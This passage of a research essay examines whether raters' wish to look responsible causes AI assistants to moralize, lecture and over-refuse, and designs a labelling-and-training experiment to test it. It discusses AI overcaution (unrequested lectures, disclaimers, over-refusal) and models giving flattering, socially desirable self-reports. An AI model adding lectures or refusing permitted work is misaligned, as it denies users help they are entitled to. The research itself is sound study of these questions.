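The bias was large in all nine models when they rated statements one at a time, and much smaller when they had to choose between two statements that sounded about equally desirable. Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their results show that models can identify the respectable answer, not that they choose it unprompted.

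The way a question is asked also affects a model's answer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, describes models that avoided claiming less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them when prompted indirectly. People often do the same in surveys. No one appears to have tested whether models that show this bias more strongly also lecture users more.

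Social desirability can also be too broad an explanation for a model's errors. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, which Kotte interprets as reluctance to use an unpleasant label. Mistral labelled 60% of harmless tweets as hate speech, which Kotte interprets as overcorrection. If both leniency and severity count as attempts to give the respectable answer, social desirability could explain almost any error.

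The models' results were more alike on abortion. About 68% of the tweets in that test opposed it, but the models estimated 28% to 44% and labelled too many tweets as neutral. Adding instructions about safety and fairness did not reliably help and lowered Mistral's estimate from 44% to 37%. Kotte notes that the three models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training caused these errors.

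### How a model could inherit the pattern from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Much of that text comes from people who wanted to make a good impression, such as job applicants, advice columnists and company spokespeople. If what people write depends on both their private opinion and their wish to look good (*v* + λ*s* in the earlier notation), a model that learns to predict their words learns the combined result. It can then write like a person protecting their reputation, without having a reputation or wanting to protect one.

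The context determines which of these patterns appears. A questionnaire about character resembles situations where people try to make a good impression, and a request for help with a crime resembles situations where they disapprove. A principle that mentions a wise and ethical person makes the respectable pattern even more likely. This would explain why the AI judge in Constitutional AI could reward harsh answers even though it had never learned from raters' choices.

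Eichstaedt suspects that both the original training text and later human feedback contribute to models' flattering self-descriptions, and Salecha says it is hard to attribute them to one stage of training. If the text is the main source, self-presentation may still be the original cause of some moralizing, but it would be self-presentation by the text's writers, who had never heard of preference labels. Changing how companies treat raters would then do little to reduce that moralizing.

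### Why another sufficient cause does not exclude this one

Refusal examples and AI judges' labels can produce over-refusal, and sometimes lectures, without human judgments of harm. This rules out the strongest version of the self-presentation claim, in which assistants lecture only because raters wanted to look responsible. It doesn't show how much that wish contributed to these behaviors in models trained on human labels.

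Suppose, again with invented figures, that refusal examples raise the share of lectures in an assistant's replies from 10% to 40% before raters compare any answers. The raters have the same private dislike of lectures as before (−0.4), and the idealized training is also the same (β = 0.1). If they follow their private views, lectures fall to about 1% of replies. If the wish to look responsible adds 0.7, lectures rise to 93%. Training the assistant without raters would correctly show that refusal examples are enough to cause lectures, but not that the raters' motive determines whether lectures remain common after training on their comparisons.

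## Experiments that would separate the explanations

To measure how much raters' motives contribute to an assistant's lectures, researchers would need to have raters label the same answers under different working conditions, then train an assistant on the labels from each condition. Nobody appears to have done this, although the labelling would cost only about $23,000 in wages.

### The answers and the conditions

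Raters choose between a complete, accurate answer and a copy of it with a sentence or two added. For the question about Acme shares, the addition could be a lecture ("It would be irresponsible to risk money your family depends on"), a protective disclaimer ("I am not a licensed adviser") or an epistemic hedge ("These figures are a year old, so check the latest ones"). A fourth kind of copy adds a neutral fact of about the same length, which indicates how much of a lecture's success is due to length alone. In a few pairs, one answer contains an obvious mistake, to check how carefully raters are working.

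The researchers assign each rater at random to one setting of each of four conditions:

| Condition | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the rater's choices | Nobody can connect them with her | A named reviewer reads them and discusses them with her |
| Guidelines | Say nothing about caution | Ask for suitable warnings and moral guidance |
| Pay | Fixed | She loses part of it if her choices differ from a hidden key |
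| Who receives the chosen answer | The rater, who picked the question | A stranger who asked the question |

These settings give 16 combinations. Another group, with private choices and fixed pay, judges answers that nobody will receive. All groups must judge the same pairs, so raters who will receive the answers pick questions from a large menu, and the other groups judge the resulting pairs.

The experiment has to separate a reviewer's disapproval from the loss of pay that may follow it. When pay is at risk, a program checks the rater's choices against the answer key and makes any deductions, so she can lose money even if no person sees her choices. When pay is fixed, the reviewer has no influence over her pay or future work. The possible loss also has to be large enough to worry her. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI, extra pay for the best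 performers did not meaningfully change their work.

Raters in every group hear the same statement about training, for example that their labels will train a test assistant with no public users, because such statements can change behaviour. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants accepted or rejected proposed splits of a sum of money. When they believed that their choices would train an AI to propose splits, they changed their behaviour to teach it fairness, even if they could not benefit. A rater might similarly choose a lecture to teach an assistant good values, which is neither self-presentation nor concern for a particular stranger. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, so the reason for the change is unclear.

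The change also persisted when participants repeated the task after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. Raters who switched groups could carry over habits in the same way, so each rater should take part in only one group.

### What each comparison isolates

The earlier predictions about who chooses lectures under which conditions lead to five comparisons. In each, a higher rate of choosing lectures in the first group than in the second supports the explanation in the last column.

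| Groups compared | What stays the same | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and private | Fixed pay | Looking responsible to others |
| Pay at risk and fixed pay | Private choices | Fear of rejected work |
| Guidelines that ask for caution and silent guidelines | Private choices, fixed pay | Following guidelines |
| Answer for a stranger and answer for nobody | Private choices, fixed pay | Concern for a stranger |
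| Answer for nobody and answer for the rater | Private choices, fixed pay | Looking responsible to oneself |

Raters who sincerely prefer caution should keep choosing it under all of these changes. The best estimate of sincere caution is how often raters still choose the lecture over the plain answer when their choices are private, their pay is fixed, the guidelines don't cover lecturing, and they will receive the answer themselves.

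The self-image comparison is the weakest, because a rater who receives the answer is also the person being lectured and may reject the lecture out of annoyance. A disclaimer such as "I am not a licensed adviser" criticizes nobody. If raters also choose fewer disclaimers in answers they will receive than in answers nobody will receive, annoyance is a less likely explanation.

If raters want to look responsible, they should favour lectures and disclaimers more when a reviewer is present, but they could favour hedges less, since a hedge can make an answer look weak. If review raises ratings equally for all the additions, including the neutral facts, raters are probably just favouring longer answers when reviewed.

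The guidelines comparison has a precedent in a simpler task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare routes taken by a vehicle in a grid game. The researchers set the points for each move, coin and destination, so they could change the instructions without changing what counted as success. They taught some participants to judge a route by the points it collected and others to judge it by the quality of its decisions, and participants' choices closely followed the rule they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. One of the rules did not carry over to a new kind of task, possibly because the training had tired participants.

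A single sentence about caution may be too weak to test whether raters follow guidelines. Raters who receive the explicit guidelines should see worked examples and pass a short quiz, while the other raters take a quiz of the same length on something else.

### Making privacy believable

A promise of privacy won't change raters' answers unless they believe it. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of protecting 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer who answered questions about their supervisors by phone. Reports of harassment did not increase significantly when the interviewer didn't record the worker's team, or when the interviewer made friendly conversation.

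A method called hard garbling worked much better. The survey system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a supervisor who saw a complaint could not be sure the worker had made it. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers under direct questioning. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers had been more willing to mention before, rose by 45%, from 9.9%.

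In a labelling experiment, the choice that needs protection is the plain answer, because a reviewer might think it careless. The platform could record the plain answer for a random 20% of pairs regardless of what the rater chose. If *p* is the share of plain answers that raters really chose, then:

recorded share = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

A recorded share of 60% would mean that raters really chose the plain answer half the time. Because of the added noise, the private groups need about one and a half times as many labels for the same precision.

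Harassed workers risked retaliation, while a rater who prefers a plain answer about shares risks very little, so privacy will probably affect labels much less than it affected harassment reports. The effect could also depend on how strong the protection is. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a registered follow-up, compares higher and lower rates of automatic complaints. Researchers could likewise overwrite 10% of labels in one group and 30% in another. If raters choose lectures to impress others, they should choose fewer as the protection increases.

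Randomness can also make people more guarded. In an older technique called randomized response, respondents roll a die that tells them whether to answer truthfully or give a set reply. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments in which respondents worried that innocent answers would look like admissions. Some estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and a few were below zero, which is impossible. Boudreau and colleagues add that respondents can ignore the die but cannot stop a computer from overwriting their answers. A rater who chose the lecture may still dislike being recorded as rejecting it, so the researchers should explain the procedure carefully and pilot it.

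Afterwards, researchers should ask raters, "Who did you think could see your choices?" It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and report how many believed the promise of privacy, because dropping raters who doubted it might leave the private group more trusting than the reviewed group.

Warnings meant to keep raters attentive, such as "we check your work", could make the private condition resemble the reviewed one. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested four attention warnings in an online survey. Three made people more attentive, but there was some evidence that the warnings also led to more socially desirable answers. The pairs with obvious mistakes can measure attention without a warning.

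### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose that private raters choose the lecture 50% of the time and reviewed raters choose it 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 independent labels

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. But labels from the same rater are not independent, because someone who likes one lecture will probably like others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for grouped data, called the Kish design effect, to study raters who share a workplace. It also applies to labels that share a rater. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between them:

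1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Each group therefore needs about 5,400 labels (1,560 × 3.45), which is 108 raters. The table shows how that number changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% against 55%, 50 labels each, correlation 0.05 | 5,400 | 108 |
| Correlation of 0.2 instead | 16,900 | 338 |
| 20 labels each instead | 3,060 | 153 |
| 50% against 60% instead | 1,350 | 27 |
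| 50% against 52.5% instead | 21,650 | 433 |

The correlation is a guess, so a pilot should measure it before the researchers decide how many raters to hire. Hiring more raters for fewer labels each is more efficient and leaves time to test every kind of addition. For example, 153 raters could each judge 20 lectures, 20 disclaimers and 20 hedges.

The comparisons that use the fewest raters determine the total sample size. With 54 raters in each of the 16 combinations, only 108 have private choices, fixed pay and the explicit guidelines. The combinations require 864 raters, and the group judging for nobody adds 108, for a total of 972. That is also enough to detect a five-point difference between the effect of review under explicit guidelines and its effect under silent ones, which would indicate whether the instructions and the wish to look responsible work together. These totals cover only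 lectures, not the extra labels that garbling requires.

Paying 972 raters $16 an hour for an hour and a half each would cost about $23,000. That rate is the starting wage for raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, according to the Guardian investigation reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

Even this experiment could miss effects that matter. With 108 raters in each group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of that size. If raters were otherwise indifferent, a 3.5-point difference could raise lectures from 10% of an assistant's replies to about 31% under the idealized training used earlier (β = 0.1), and a 5-point difference could raise them to about 45%.

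### Guesswork, unusual raters and mild questions

Raters may guess what the researchers hope to find and choose accordingly. De Quidt and colleagues measured an average demand effect of about 6.5 points, larger than the difference this experiment is designed to detect. Putting each rater in only one group and mixing in ordinary pairs make the purpose harder to guess. The researchers could also tell a small extra group that they expect people to prefer lectures. If that barely changes the group's choices, guesswork is unlikely to explain the main result.

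Crowdworkers recruited for an afternoon also differ from the staff of labelling contractors. According to the Guardian investigation, GlobalLogic assigns the same cases to several raters and holds meetings to settle disagreements. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Defending a choice to a colleague in a meeting is probably more uncomfortable than getting a message from an unfamiliar reviewer, so an experiment on crowdworkers could underestimate the effect of an audience. The experiment could also overestimate the effect, because experienced staff may have stopped worrying about individual labels.

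Repeating the experiment with a contractor's staff would help, but raters who settle their disagreements together are no longer independent. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a cluster, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Comparing one reviewed office with one private office would therefore reveal very little, so the researchers would need to assign many small teams at random.

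The choice of questions could also hide a real effect. Choosing a plain answer about how to blow up a balloon doesn't make a rater look irresponsible, and almost everyone would reject a plain answer about making a bomb. The experiment needs questions between these extremes, about subjects such as debt, drinking, medication or an affair. A pilot can find pairs of answers on which raters choosing in private split almost evenly, since a slight pressure to look responsible would change the most choices on those pairs.

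A separate group of people can rate how responsible a rater would look for choosing each answer. This measures the quantity *s* in the earlier formulas without relying on the raters' own choices. If self-presentation leads raters to choose lectures, review should increase those choices most on pairs where *s* is high. Sensitive questions are harder to include in the groups that judge for themselves, since few people will pick a question about their own drug use from a menu. Comparisons with those groups will therefore apply mainly to milder subjects.

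### From labels to trained assistants

The researchers then fit a separate reward model to the labels from each group. A model cannot learn what makes a good answer in general from a few thousand labels about lectures, so the researchers add the same large set of ordinary preference labels to each group's data. They also keep the starting model and the order of the training examples the same. If the platform overwrote 20% of the private labels, the researchers have to overwrite copies of the other groups' labels at the same rate. Otherwise the overwriting alone will make the private reward model disfavour lectures.

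Comparing the reward models' accuracy would not be enough, because two models can be almost equally accurate but have very different effects in training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of the HH-RLHF data and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was much more sensitive, halving at about 16% swapped labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

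A better measure is the reward for the lecture itself. For several hundred new questions, the researchers score the same answer with a lecture and with a neutral sentence of the same length, then average the difference. The neutral sentence matters even more here than it did with raters. Wu found that the correlation between score and length rose as the labels became noisier, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. Careless raters could therefore produce a reward model that favours lectures for the length they add.

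Carelessness can also make a real preference look weaker. Raters who expect a review may work harder, which would make all their preferences look stronger. If the reviewed group's model gives more reward both for lectures and for correcting obvious mistakes, some of the difference in reward for lectures is probably due to effort.

Each reward model needs to be trained several times to measure how much results vary by chance in training. Wu trained five copies of the small model and three of the large one at each level of swapping, but these runs don't show how much results would vary with other raters. To estimate that, researchers can repeatedly draw a random sample of raters from each group, allowing repeats, and retrain the model on those raters' labels.

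Wu also used a less compute-intensive substitute for training an assistant. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. When half of the labels were swapped, the reward model trained on the original labels rated the selected answers no better than random ones, even though the faulty model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. To study lectures, researchers could have coders count how many of each model's selected answers contain one, without telling the coders which group the model came from.

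If those counts differ, the last step is to train assistants with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, with the same penalty for drifting from it. The starting assistant has to lecture occasionally, because training has little effect on a behaviour that almost never occurs. If the labels and rewards differ between groups but the finished assistants lecture equally often, self-presentation would be a real bias among raters but not an important cause of moralizing in assistants trained this way.

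### Cheaper tests

People are unreliable at reporting their own reasons, so asking raters why they chose an answer would give weak evidence, though it would cost almost nothing. Wu had 50 online workers compare pairs of answers and then justify their choices. On some trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to detect 91% of these swaps. One worker chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Some workers may have noticed a swap without mentioning it, since 40% showed some form of awareness during or after the task.

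A list experiment, which hides each person's reply in a count, would let raters admit a motive without anyone knowing who had it. At the end of the main experiment, half of the raters would say how many of four ordinary reasons, such as length or clarity, had influenced them. The other half would see the same list plus "wanting to look responsible". Based on the precision Blair and colleagues report for such surveys, 972 raters would give a margin of error of about 12 points. The method would reveal only reasons that raters know about and are embarrassed to admit, and Wu's results suggest that many reasons are not of that kind.

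Researchers can also ask raters to predict what others would choose. A rater who picks the lecture but expects most people to prefer the plain answer may privately prefer the plain answer herself and assume that others do too. She may also believe she is more careful than most people, or be wrong about what they prefer. The predictions are more useful if raters make separate ones for their colleagues and their reviewer. If raters in the reviewed group choose what they think the reviewer wants, even when they expect their colleagues to disagree, they are probably adjusting their choices to suit the reviewer.

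Some existing datasets record which person gave each label, and researchers could invite those people to complete a social desirability scale. Such scales contain flattering statements that are true of hardly anyone, such as "I have never been rude." PRISM had 1,396 participants, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.08 between scale scores and preference for careful answers if they all replied. But a person with a high score may be unusually considerate and might sincerely prefer careful answers, so a correlation would be weak evidence for self-presentation. Finding no correlation would be somewhat more informative, if the scale predicted the same people's answers to other sensitive questions.

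Most archives lack the information these tests need. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public preference data usually include the request, the answers and the choice, often with a time but less reliably with the rater's identity. Ghafouri and colleagues list what different consistency checks require, including items repeated across sessions, reworded items and a random order of presentation. None of this shows who was watching the rater. A labelling company could also record when each rater heard from a reviewer, then check whether her choices became more cautious afterwards.

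Companies could also study their own guideline changes. The Guardian investigation describes two at Google's contractors. In December 2024, raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, including those on health. In April 2025, a new document said that a model repeating a user's hate speech or explicit material was not a safety violation if the model had not generated the material itself.

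A company with dated labels could compare prompts that a new rule affected with prompts that it did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the April document raters chose lecturing replies less often, falling from 60% to 50% on prompts containing slurs and from 42% to 40% on cooking questions. Subtracting the general decline of two points from the ten-point decline on slur prompts leaves eight points that might be due to the new rule.

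Other changes around the same time could still distort the result. One rater said the rule on slurs had changed in February, two months before the document, so the start date is unclear. The contractor was laying off staff in 2025, and the remaining raters may have had different tastes. Another rater's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. New versions of the model would also have given raters different answers to compare. Even without these problems, the comparison would mainly test whether raters follow guidelines. Testing self-presentation this way requires a change in who sees the labels, such as when some offices introduce reviews before others.

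### Fixing the predictions in advance

With several comparisons and kinds of addition, some differences will look important by chance. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand which results would count for or against each explanation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk provide a model for this in their framework for auditing the effects of raters' stress. They suspect that distressed raters come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. They make five predictions:

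1. Raters' preference for such answers grows with their exposure to distressing content.
2. Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, working in different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
4. On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
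5. On prompts between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively instead of giving a stock refusal.

Every prediction except the third is paired with the result expected if training had only made models warmer in general. Testing the first prediction requires companies' private records of individual raters. The proposed tests of the others use 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral matters and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, with and without a system prompt.

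The framework also requires researchers to drop unreliable measures. Automatic classifications must agree with independent human ones with a kappa above 0.6, and continuous measures need a reliability coefficient above 0.7. A difference between models in how strongly they show the pattern on distress prompts counts only if it exceeds 0.3 standard deviations and remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

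Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet reported results. Their planned pilot compares three successive training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the measures work. It cannot show that stress caused any difference, which they say would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

Their threshold for differences would be too high for the labelling experiment. When choices are almost evenly split, 0.3 standard deviations is 15 percentage points, three times the five-point effect the experiment is designed to detect. A more suitable rule would count an explanation as supported if the whole confidence interval for its comparison is above zero. If the whole interval is below five points, the experiment has ruled out an effect of that size. Correcting for all five comparisons raises the requirement from 108 to 161 raters per group.

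The borderline safety prompts could also help separate stress from self-presentation. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right, stressed raters should favour warm engagement with someone who mentions suicide. Raters who want to look responsible should more often favour a standard referral to a hotline, which nobody is likely to criticize. If both effects are common, they could cancel out in the labels. Only an experiment that varied the raters' audience and their exposure to distressing material separately would then detect them.
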